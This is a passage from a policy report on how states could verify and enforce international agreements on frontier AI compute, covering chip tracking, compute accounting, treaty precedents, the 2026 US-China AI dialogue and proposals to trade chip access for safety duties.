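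Each government would first declare its large AI data centres, the chips in them and the large training runs they host. Baker and colleagues would count only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, which would exempt universities and most companies. The declarations would also have to settle who is responsible for what. Private companies own most American data centres, so the United States would probably need a new law to let inspectors in. Chinese companies also rent machines in Southeast Asia, which a treaty limited to home territory would miss.

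A training run is the most sensitive item to declare. A developer could declare a model without showing it by handing over a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters computed from the model's files. Nobody can reconstruct the model from the string. But if inspectors later compute the fingerprint of the files in use and get a different string, they know someone has changed the files.

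Inspectors would then check the declared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says they could start at once by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leaves. Later, chips might report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and because no signal travels faster than light, a very quick reply to a server in Singapore would prove the chip was near Singapore. This would spare both countries many visits. However, a state that extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place.

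Inspectors who have found a chip still do not know what it is being used for, so they would also need compute accounting. The operator records every job, inspectors confirm a sample, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) remain for a forbidden run. For example, a data centre might have 10,000 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 7 million chip-hours, and the site has 7.2 million in a 30-day month. If the operator can account for 95 percent of them, 360,000 remain each month, and a secret run would take more than nineteen months.

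One such site is reassuring, but twenty would leave 7.2 million chip-hours unexplained every month, enough for a training run if their owner could link the sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that an owner could combine groups of perhaps 5,000 chips this way, so inspectors might have to watch fairly small data centres too.

Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that could help confirm an operator's records. Network taps would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job. Sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use to estimate how much computing took place. Inspectors could also repeat parts of a declared job in a small data centre that both governments had secured, to see whether they got the same result.

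Another method restricts what the chips can do instead of monitoring them. Training a model across many machines requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions requires very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests connecting a group of, say, 128 chips closely to one another but giving the group only a low-bandwidth connection to the outside. The group could still serve users but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables but would not have to see any code.

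Inspecting declared sites is easier than finding undeclared ones, which a cheat would use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory over searching for hidden buildings, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. But tracking chips this way would be politically awkward for China and the United States. Most American-designed AI chips come from plants in Taiwan, whose government Beijing does not recognise, and China would need those plants' production records to trust an American chip count. The United States would need similar records from Chinese plants that it is trying to hold back with export controls.

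Inspectors might also have to test models. The owner could place the model in a sealed part of a chip that runs only software both sides have approved, so that the testers never see the model and the owner cannot alter the test. The fingerprint would show whether the tested model was the one in use. The tests are less reliable than these safeguards, because researchers still cannot measure many of the properties that matter. Rules in general have a related limit, according to Baker and colleagues, because inspectors may prove that a model stayed below some number of operations without proving that it is safe.

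Each side would learn different things from inspections. American inspectors would find out how many chips China has, including smuggled ones, and how well its domestic chips perform. Chinese inspectors would learn less from a list of sites, because American companies announce their data centres and report their spending to investors, but they would find out whether American laboratories were training something beyond the agreed limit. An accidental leak would probably hurt the United States more, since its models are ahead.

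### Readiness and cost

Most of these methods do not yet work well enough to catch a determined government. The table combines assessments from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) and Baker and colleagues (2025).

| Method | What it could confirm | Readiness | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits, chip counts, cameras | Declared chips are where they should be | Usable now | Foreign inspectors enter sensitive sites |
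| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Staff know of no breach | Usable with little preparation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| National intelligence | No hidden sites or secret projects | In use | The other side cannot check the findings |
| Limits on outside connections | Chips cannot join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology | Restricts how owners use their chips |
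| Network taps | Chips ran only the declared job | Needs research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors and repeated jobs | Declared work adds up to the total | Needs research | Needs separate data centres that both sides trust |
| Security features inside chips | A record of what each chip did | Some versions common, but not secure enough | Owners may have to replace older chips |

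Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checks, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat. Three layers use technology (features inside chips, network taps and sensors) and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work). They expect that a state could get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. The human layers are available sooner but would be uneven between China and the United States, because an engineer who reported a breach in China would take a greater personal risk than one in California. The paper lists protecting whistleblowers from their own state among the problems to solve.

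*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more hopeful about an early start, arguing that inspectors can often make up for missing devices with greater physical access if governments want an agreement badly enough. But the methods available today are the most intrusive, and those that would protect secrets best are still in development. An agreement signed soon would therefore require both sides to expose more than they would under one signed several years from now. Some devices could arrive fairly quickly. The same study estimated that developers could design and test one kind of secure processor, attached to existing chips, in less than two years.

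The inspection budget is unlikely to be the obstacle. The IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on checking nuclear material worldwide. Even at ten times that amount, AI inspection would cost little compared with the tens of billions of dollars that companies spend on the largest data centres. Replacing insecure chips would be far more expensive, as would interrupting a training run for an inspection if a competitor outside the agreement kept working.

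### Equal terms and the nuclear precedent

The IAEA, which advocates of an AI agency often cite, does not inspect all states equally. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the IAEA check all their civilian nuclear material. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, those that had tested a weapon before 1967, and does not require them to accept such checks. Each has volunteered a list of civilian facilities, of which the IAEA inspects only a few. China is one of the five, so it already benefits from this inequality.

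An AI treaty on this pattern could give lighter inspection to states that had frontier AI before a certain date. If only the United States qualified, China would have no reason to join. If both qualified, China might be content, and the two governments could agree more quickly because neither would have to reveal much. But the treaty would fail at its main task, because lighter inspection would exempt the data centres that matter from full inspection. The nuclear treaty tries to stop weapons from spreading to more states, whereas a treaty on frontier AI would mostly restrain the states that already have it. Developing states would also notice that they had accepted stricter checks than the two countries creating the danger.

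The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is closer to equal inspection. China and the United States both belong, and both must declare relevant plants and admit inspectors under the same rules. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of another. The equality is weaker in practice, though. An American law allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples out of the country for analysis. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. China could reasonably expect similar exceptions in an American law on AI inspection, and would probably write some of its own.

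A treaty can also apply equal rules but set unequal limits. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited British, American and Japanese battleship tonnage to a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Japan's smaller share was arguably generous for its economy, but nationalists resented it as an insult, and the government renounced the treaty in 1934. An AI treaty that gave China a lower ceiling on chips might cause the same resentment, even if its inspections were fair.

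### What a say in standards could include

A vote on the rules matters more in AI than in most fields, because the agency would have to keep lowering its compute ceiling as algorithms improved. Whoever sets the next ceiling may have more influence than those who negotiated the first. A government that expects to lose votes on the ceiling would see membership as an open-ended commitment. In the joining condition, a say in standards therefore mainly reduces C, the cost China expects from its safety duties.

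| Form of influence | What China would gain | What it would cost the United States and others |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent board seat | Early sight of proposals and a part in choosing the agency's leaders | Less freedom to settle matters among allies |
| Favourable voting rules | Power to stop a ceiling or test aimed at China | Slower decisions, or none in an emergency |
| The headquarters | Prestige and closeness to the staff | A risk that the host's spies would reach inspectors' files |
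| Authorship of technical standards | Tests that suit Chinese models and methods | Costs for companies that work differently |
| Recognition of each other's tests | Chinese developers could sell abroad after one test at home | Reliance on testers whom other governments do not supervise |

Offering China a board seat would concede little, since no serious agency could leave China off its board. The IAEA gives seats to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and China has long had one. The main bargaining would be over voting rules. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the most important decisions need 85 percent of the votes, so the United States can block them alone with its share of about 16.5 percent. China has the world's second-largest economy but only about 6 percent of the votes, too few for a veto.

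IMF members agreed in 2010 to increase China's share, but the US Congress took until the end of 2015 to approve the change. By then China had founded the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Major decisions at the bank need three quarters of the votes, and China has more than a quarter, so it can veto them, which it cannot do at the IMF. The delay in Congress was probably only one of China's motives. Still, the episode suggests that China builds its own institutions when others deny it a say, and it has since founded WAICO.

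China's record in technical standards bodies is longer. Chinese nationals led the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, from 2015 to 2022, and have also served as presidents of the two main private standards organisations, ISO and IEC. Chinese companies send many engineers to committees and submit many proposals, sometimes successfully. In 2016 the body that writes mobile phone standards adopted an error-correcting method that Huawei had championed for 5G's control signals, but chose a method that other companies preferred for the data itself.

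Other Chinese proposals failed. ISO members rejected a Chinese standard for wireless security in 2006, and after 2019 a plan from Huawei and its partners to redesign the internet's basic protocols stalled at the ITU when Western governments and engineers opposed it. China protested over the wireless vote but did not leave ISO. This record gives Washington some reason to think that China can have a say in standards without controlling them, and that it will stay in an organisation where it sometimes loses.

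It is weaker evidence for an agency with inspectors. A government that loses a vote on a compute ceiling may have to stop its most important military and economic project, whereas a company that loses a vote on phone signals pays royalties to a competitor. Political pressure also affects technical votes. In 2018 the Chinese computer maker Lenovo had to defend itself against public accusations that it had betrayed Huawei in the 5G decision. China's delegates to an AI agency would hardly be free to vote on technical merit, and America's might not be either.

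Who writes the standards also matters to states outside the US-China rivalry. Chinese companies have proposed ITU standards for facial recognition, and many developing countries adopt ITU standards because they lack their own standards bodies. If China drafted the agency's tests, it could help its companies in those markets and perhaps weaken protections against surveillance. Chinese officials could raise a similar objection to American drafting, since it might build in the methods of American laboratories.

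Recognition of tests could begin with American and Chinese testers examining the same openly published model and comparing results. This would show each side how far it could rely on the other's testing, and neither would have to reveal any secrets. Full recognition would be much harder, because a Chinese certificate would then allow a model into the American market even though Chinese testers work under a government with a strong interest in the result. China was not a member of the network of AI safety institutes that several governments launched in San Francisco in November 2024.

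### Secrets, the lagging side and the veto

Inspection could be used for espionage. A network tap captures the traffic a rival would most like to read, and each government would worry that the other had hidden something in a device. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that unrestrained verification could compromise sensitive information and concentrate power. They propose devices that both sides examine before use, analysis that keeps the underlying data private, and a rule that several parties must approve any enforcement action carried out through the chips. These protections are credible engineering goals, but they would be incomplete in an early agreement. Governments would have to decide whether counting chips and interviewing staff, which would reveal less, gave enough assurance to justify the information they did reveal.

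Some critics would object that equal terms favour the side that is behind. Suppose the agency forbade any model more capable than today's best American one. If McGuire is right that China trails by eight months, it could catch up within a year, while American companies could build nothing better. The United States would have given up its lead in return for China's promise to stop at the same point.

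Whether that is a bad exchange depends on what the agreement limits. Under a ceiling on models, American companies would keep their much larger stock of chips and could run many more copies of a permitted model, which matters for the economy and probably for war. A freeze on chip stocks would preserve the American advantage and leave China permanently behind, so Beijing would probably reject it. Equal terms do not always help the country that is behind, but the versions China is likely to accept do require the leader to give something up. Sullivan, who wants the largest possible lead, would refuse them, but a government that feared its own laboratories' next models as well as China's might accept them.

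Giving China a vote can also end up giving it a veto. If China could block any finding against itself, inspectors could still report violations, but the agency could not act on them. The United States would want the same protection, which would leave the agency unable to act against either of the states it most needed to restrain. The UN Security Council often fails in this way when a permanent member is involved.

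The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for inspections. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it. The accused state cannot vote, so it would need 31 other members on its side. An AI agency could require large majorities both to set new limits and to stop inspections. China would then have real influence over the limits but little power to block an inspection of itself. China might refuse these terms, and so might the US Senate, which would have to approve a treaty.

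Careful voting rules do not prevent all obstruction. The World Trade Organization adopts dispute rulings unless all members object, which should make a veto impossible. But its appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges. An AI agency would need a way to fill its inspection and testing posts even when a powerful member objected.

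### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks, but none of the steps they took in 2026 involves verification. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials thought the talks agreed at the Beijing summit in May would help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Such talks can provide a little assurance, though each side chooses what to reveal.

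US and Chinese officials discussed AI again in New York on 20 September (The Korea Times, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry later said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then visited Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but each government announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

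*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese announcements of the dialogue, which differ slightly. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese State Council called it the AI Dialogue and promised the next exchange "in November 2026". Both said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits.

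Treasury Secretary Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not give either country the right to test the other's models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list testing among the subjects.

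The incident channel is meant to let either government warn the other quickly about a serious failure of one of its models. As of mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after a warning. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, a writer for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, who worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The channel also relies on each government to disclose its own incidents, because there are no inspection rules that would forbid hiding them.

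Trump and Xi discussed AI in an hour-long meeting at Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. More than a week later, Udinmwen observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. Even with an explanation, compliance would be very hard to check, because an inspector who examined a weapon's software could not be sure that officers would use the same version in a war.

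It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and by early December neither appeared to have published an account of a meeting or its results. They may have met privately, or they may count the leaders' conversation at the Shenzhen summit as the exchange, since Bessent had said the summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

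Washington has not offered China equality either. After Shenzhen, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reported. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects any cooperation to begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

The incident channel could still help with inspection. In 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices linked by a direct line, to lower the chance of an accidental war. They soon used the centers to send notices required by their missile treaties, including notices of inspections. An AI channel with permanent staff and agreed definitions could carry declarations of data centres and training runs in the same way. The two governments using it would first have to agree to make them, and neither has publicly proposed this to the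 other.

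## Access to chips and models in return for safety duties

Equal inspection would do little for a developing state, which has few data centres to open and no rival laboratory to watch. It mostly lacks computing power and good models. Some writers therefore propose an access club in which only states that accept safety duties would get chips, computing time or the use of advanced models. They take the idea from nuclear diplomacy, where governments have traded peaceful technology for inspections since the 1950s.

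### The nuclear bargain

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to apply safeguards, its system of nuclear accounting and inspection. Eisenhower's uranium pool stayed small because the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply reactors and fuel directly to countries they chose.

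The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, made this an explicit exchange. States that renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspection get a recognised right to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV, along with a commitment from members to exchange equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. Article III bars members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to these states unless safeguards cover it. The treaty has 191 parties, though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left.

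The bargain excludes outsiders from trade more than from aid. The IAEA's technical cooperation programme pays for things like radiotherapy, crop breeding and training, and any IAEA member can apply, even one outside the treaty such as Pakistan. Trade rules became stricter after 1974, when India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members since 1992 have refused major sales to nearly all states that keep some nuclear facilities outside safeguards. The AI proposals mostly copy this trade rule.

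The IAEA's aid is modest. Members pay for most of it through the Technical Cooperation Fund, which has lately had an annual target of a little under €100 million. About 150 countries and territories receive help, so the average is around €650,000 each. Contributions to the fund are voluntary and tend to fall somewhat short of the target, but members must pay into the regular budget, which provides roughly €150 million a year for safeguards.

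Developing members have complained about this difference for decades. In their view, inspections mainly serve the security of richer states and have guaranteed funding, while the aid that poorer states joined for depends on goodwill. They want aid funds that are "sufficient, assured and predictable", a phrase that recurs in the agency's resolutions. They contribute little of the money, but they have votes, and members usually settle the budget by consensus. A group of developing states can therefore hold up an increase for safeguards until aid rises too. In 2003, the United States sought the first large increase in the safeguards budget in many years, and members agreed to it as part of a package that also raised the target for the aid fund.

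An AI agency that both inspected data centres and distributed benefits would probably face the same haggling. Its inspection budget would depend partly on how much rich members gave to poor ones. This link would put safety at risk, but it would also give poor members some protection, because donors who neglected aid could expect disputes over inspections.

The trade rule has proved easier to relax. In 2008, after heavy American lobbying, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India, which had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. India placed its civilian reactors under safeguards but kept its arsenal. As a big market with a powerful backer, it gained the trade without accepting the treaty's main duty. An AI access club would face similar requests, and each exemption would make membership seem a worse deal to the states that had accepted all the duties.

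### Four proposals for AI

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) gave the AI version of this exchange its best-known name. Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The 2023 certification plan by Robert Trager and others would use trade restrictions. The strictest version is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that thinks AI far beyond human ability would probably kill everyone.

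| Proposal | What members get | What members must do | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | A choice of benefits, such as cheap model access, computing, training or cash | Regulate frontier AI and keep risky chips and models from non-members | Loss of frontier chips, cloud computing and models |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Permission to buy the best chips in bulk | Meet an AI agency's safeguards and track their chips | No bulk purchases until they comply |
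| Certification (Trager and others) | Normal trade in AI with other certified countries | Pass a review of their national rules | Members refuse their AI products and may refuse to sell them chips |
| Draft treaty (MIRI) | Chips, supervised computing and help with costs | Declare chip clusters and obey limits on training and research | Refusal of chips, then sanctions and, at the extreme, force |

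O'Keefe designed his three commitments to support one another. Benefit sharing compensates members for the cost of regulation, and export controls stop outsiders from undercutting members with laxer rules. The states that stand to gain most from AI would have to fund the benefits, and recipients would take the lead in saying which benefits they wanted. The agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities, so a country that used only such models would have little to regulate. The organisation's experts and other members would review each country's compliance, and a country that failed could lose its membership and its supply.

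He also sees a risk that a member might collect chips or model weights, then leave and keep them. His list of possible benefits includes no model weights, and most items on it are services or payments that donors could stop. That protects the club, though it may make the offer less attractive to a government that wants its own equipment.

Belfield offers something narrower, a licence to buy chips. His agreement would cover only the most advanced AI chips, which he and his coauthors estimated at less than 1 percent of high-end chips. Governments would start by giving each chip an identity number and recording every transfer, which he thinks could begin with reports from only six companies. Later they would audit suppliers, require security features on the chips, and finally withhold chips from countries that stayed out of the AI agency. Members could reassess a refused country if it came into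 compliance.

Under his plan, exporters could sell chips with limited connections, which hinder large-scale training, to countries they would not trust with unrestricted chips. This would suit developing states well, because most of them want to run models for hospitals, schools and businesses and would lose little from the limit.

However, a licence has no value to a government that cannot afford the chips. The most advanced AI servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, not including electricity and staff. Belfield's agreement might persuade Saudi Arabia or Malaysia, but a low-income state would need something closer to O'Keefe's subsidies.

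Trager and his coauthors rely more on markets. Their body would check whether a country's rules and enforcement met international standards, while the country supervised its own companies. Certified countries would refuse to import AI products, or goods made with AI, from uncertified ones. This would mainly raise X, the cost of being left out, in the joining condition (qR + pB + X > C). That cost could be high for a country such as the Philippines, which sells business services to rich countries and increasingly needs AI to do so, but it would be low for a country that exports copper and coffee, unless members also banned chip sales to it.

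Members of the MIRI treaty would accept by far the heaviest duties. Within 120 days, each would have to move every cluster of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, into declared and monitored facilities. It would also have to update its chip register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations for everyone. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. Members would also have to ban some research into better training methods.

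In return, officials would by default approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to anyone else. Every transfer of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the consent of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. A developing member could therefore buy chips but could not count on building its own chip industry. It could use the chips to run existing models and to develop narrow applications, for instance in medicine or self-driving cars.

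MIRI acknowledges that monitoring would cost small countries a lot relative to their economies. It wants richer members to share those costs, provide technical help, and let members use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. The founding powers would also do much of the early monitoring, so later entrants would pay less. MIRI expects access to chips to be a strong incentive to join, because a country that stayed out could not buy new ones, even to replace those that wore out.

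MIRI's offer also comes with threats. Members could ban imports of AI services from non-members and sabotage prohibited research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says members could carry out targeted cyber or military operations against a state's facilities if it tried to build superintelligence and other methods failed. A typical developing state would never come close to trying that, but it would be joining a body whose two leading members could decide which research to prohibit.

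### American policy since 2025

The United States came closest to an access club in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could import advanced AI chips almost freely. About two dozen states under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could expect refusal. Every other country, including India, Brazil, Switzerland and Israel, received a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027. A government could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. Approved data-centre companies could exceed the quota if they met security standards.

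The conditions were meant to prevent theft and resale. No country had to test models or regulate its own developers to receive chips. The quota was not a safety limit either, because at the chip performance assumed in the inspection example, 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about six days.

The quotas also mattered only to some countries. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and at that price a full quota would have cost roughly $1.6 billion. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year, worth about $53 million, did not count towards the quota, so the limit would have affected few low-income states. It gave Washington bargaining power with countries that wanted very large data centres, such as India, Malaysia and the Gulf monarchies, but little with poorer ones such as Malawi.

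The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody learned whether governments would have signed the agreements. The administration said, among other things, that the rule would damage relations with the countries in the middle tier. It turned to separate deals instead, and in November 2025 it allowed companies backed by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements.

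The Emirates also provide the best evidence that access can change behaviour. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, removed Chinese equipment from its data centres and sold its stakes in Chinese companies while it sought American chips and an investment from Microsoft, which came to $1.5 billion in 2024. The concession was large and quick, but it involved commercial ties with China, which Washington could check fairly easily, and G42 did not open its models to inspectors.

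Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing supplies of minerals, chips and energy, imposes no safety duties on its members. Seven countries founded it in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026 (ITIF, *Pax Silica Timeline*, 2026). The European Union joined in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Other members include Argentina, Costa Rica, India, Kazakhstan and the Philippines (Combs, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). In the founding *Pax Silica Declaration*, signatories commit to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and agree that trustworthy systems are essential to their security and prosperity. Ten members signed a further declaration in November that made protecting AI supply chains a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI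 Supply Chains*, 2026).

Pax Silica favours lighter regulation than an access club would require. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries signed a separate AI statement in June 2026, promising to favour growth over strict rules. A government that signed it would have to explain why it was changing course if it later adopted the rules that an AI agency requires. However, Pax Silica also shows that a few developing states can offer more than compliance with rules. Argentina has lithium and the Philippines has nickel, and both could ask for computing in return.

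Membership has not guaranteed access to chips. Singapore is one of the seven founders, yet in November 2026 the US Commerce Department began to require new licences for advanced chip sales to it and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a high risk that buyers there would pass the chips on. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says companies with sales under way have 90 days to get the licences. The US government may have good grounds for the rule, since smuggling through third countries is a real problem. But governments deciding whether to join will notice that a founder faced new restrictions within a year.

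The "trusted partner" idea extended conditional access from chips to models. In June 2026 Washington made Anthropic, an American AI company, suspend foreigners' use of its most advanced models on security grounds. Days later, at the G7 summit in Évian, France, leaders discussed exempting a limited number of trusted partners. Diplomats told Reuters that these could be countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Pressure for access came mainly from Europe. President Macron wanted Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding software flaws, to help defend power, water and health networks. The leaders of Brazil, Kenya and India also attended the summit, but there is no public sign that the scheme was designed for countries like theirs.

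Washington restored the models about two weeks after the summit, and the idea of a club of countries then became vague. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* uses the same phrase, "trusted partner", for an American programme that gives companies advanced models before their public release. The government has not published the framework for reviewing such models. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed among the unknowns whether the framework stops American companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A developing state could not plan around such an offer because it could not find out how to qualify.

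Washington has repeatedly made access conditional, and some foreign companies and governments have accepted its conditions. Those conditions concerned China, theft and resale. They overlap with one safety duty under an AI agency, not passing dangerous chips or models to outsiders, but they don't cover domestic AI rules or inspection of what the chips are doing. No government has yet tested whether a country would accept these further duties in exchange for computing power.

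### When outsiders have another supplier

If a country can get similar chips and models elsewhere without inspections, an access club can offer it only an advantage in quality or price. O'Keefe wrote in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. Belfield notes that many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear product has 6 to 59 manufacturers. On those figures, chips are easier to withhold than nuclear equipment.

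O'Keefe concedes that his club would be seriously weakened if China built an independent chip industry and stayed outside. China is still far from having such an industry. McGuire estimates that its chip output is tiny compared with that of American firms, and Chinese companies want all of it for themselves.

But a supplier that is too small to compete at the frontier can still weaken an offer to small states. One twentieth of Huawei's estimated output of AI chips in 2025 would be 10,000 to 35,000 chips, enough to give several small countries a national computing centre each. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement within about a day, after it attracted attention in Washington. The episode shows that even a few thousand chips can matter politically, and that American pressure can still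 stop a deal.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, do more to weaken the club's other main benefit, access to models. Chinese companies publish many of the best ones, which are months behind the leading American models. A ministry can download one for free, adapt it to a local language and run it without anyone's permission. Many of them can run on a single server with eight top chips, well below the 16 chips at which MIRI's treaty would require monitoring. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect.

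Open-weight models reduce what a club can ask for in return for model access, but they may increase what it can ask for in return for computing power. A country that gets a model for free still needs chips to run it for millions of people.

Under the joining condition, an alternative supplier can change a state's decision. In the earlier invented example, a developing state valued an inducement at 20, gave it an even chance of arriving, and joined because its total of 17.5 exceeded the burden of joining, which was 12. Suppose Chinese chips and free models would give the state 12 of those 20 points without any duties. The club's offer then adds only 8, so pB, the inducement's value multiplied by its chance of arriving, falls from 10 to 4. The total falls to 2.5 + 4 + 5 = 11.5, which is less than 12, so the state stays out.

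| What the state can get outside the club | Extra value of joining (B) | pB | Sum | Result (C = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 10 | 17.5 | Joins |
| Some free models and a few chips, worth 6 | 14 | 7 | 14.5 | Joins |
| Good free models and adequate chips, worth 12 | 8 | 4 | 11.5 | Stays out |

The club has three ways to respond. It can improve its offer, for example by adding money or engineers, which costs its rich members more. It can reduce the duties, which may be sensible for most developing states, since a country without frontier developers or large data centres has little to inspect. Such a country's most important duty is to stop traders from sending chips onward, which requires competent customs officers more than AI experts. Or the club can penalise states that stay out with import bans, as Trager and his coauthors suggest.

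Belfield, one of the club's supporters, also points out that chips become outdated so fast that nobody can stockpile them for long, so members who withhold the next generation keep their influence. This is true for a company that wants to train frontier models, but less so for a health ministry, which can run a useful model on four-year-old chips until they fail. The newest models also appeal to anyone who has to defend against attacks. Macron asked for Mythos because defenders need tools as good as those of their attackers, and the same reasoning applies to a bank in Nairobi. Unfortunately, access to these models is both the club's most exclusive benefit and among its most dangerous.

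If China joined, countries that refused to join would have to go without new chips. MIRI thinks that no country outside a coalition of China, the United States and their close allies would have a realistic chance of producing top AI hardware. MIRI's treaty would also require Chinese developers to stop training more capable models, although it could not recall weights they had already published.

A club without China can probably attract countries that want the best American technology, but it will have to offer more than China does, including whatever WAICO provides without safety duties. An agreement between the United States and China would make the world safer if it worked, but it would also remove developing states' main alternative, so a club that included both powers could set much harder terms. Developing states therefore have most to gain by bargaining before such an agreement, while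 the two powers still compete for their support.

### Whether conditional access is coercion

Many governments would call such a club blackmail, because its members control a technology that others increasingly need and would release it only to countries that let in inspectors and follow rules written elsewhere. Belfield expects critics to say that his agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would unfairly allow some states a dangerous capability and deny it to others. Even rich allies resent this kind of treatment. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the trusted-partner idea as a ranking of Washington's friends, in which one ally gets broad access, another limited access and a third none.

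Whether the charge is fair depends on what each country would have had without the club. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1969 that a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than in the normal course of events, and an offer if it would leave them better off. By that standard, the same proposal from a club can be an offer to one country and a threat to another. A poor state that could never have bought 2,000 advanced chips gains if members give it that many in return for inspections, but an Indonesian company that could buy chips without a licence until November 2026 loses if its government must now accept conditions to get the same chips.

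Belfield replies that countries no longer buy chips in a free market. American export controls already affect buyers everywhere, and he expects them to last. Under his proposed agreement, a country would at least know what it must do to get chips. This is a fair answer to Chinese complaints, because China faces refusal today and would gain a way to get chips. It is a weaker answer for countries that can still buy most of what they want, and it would not persuade anyone who thinks the controls themselves are unjust.

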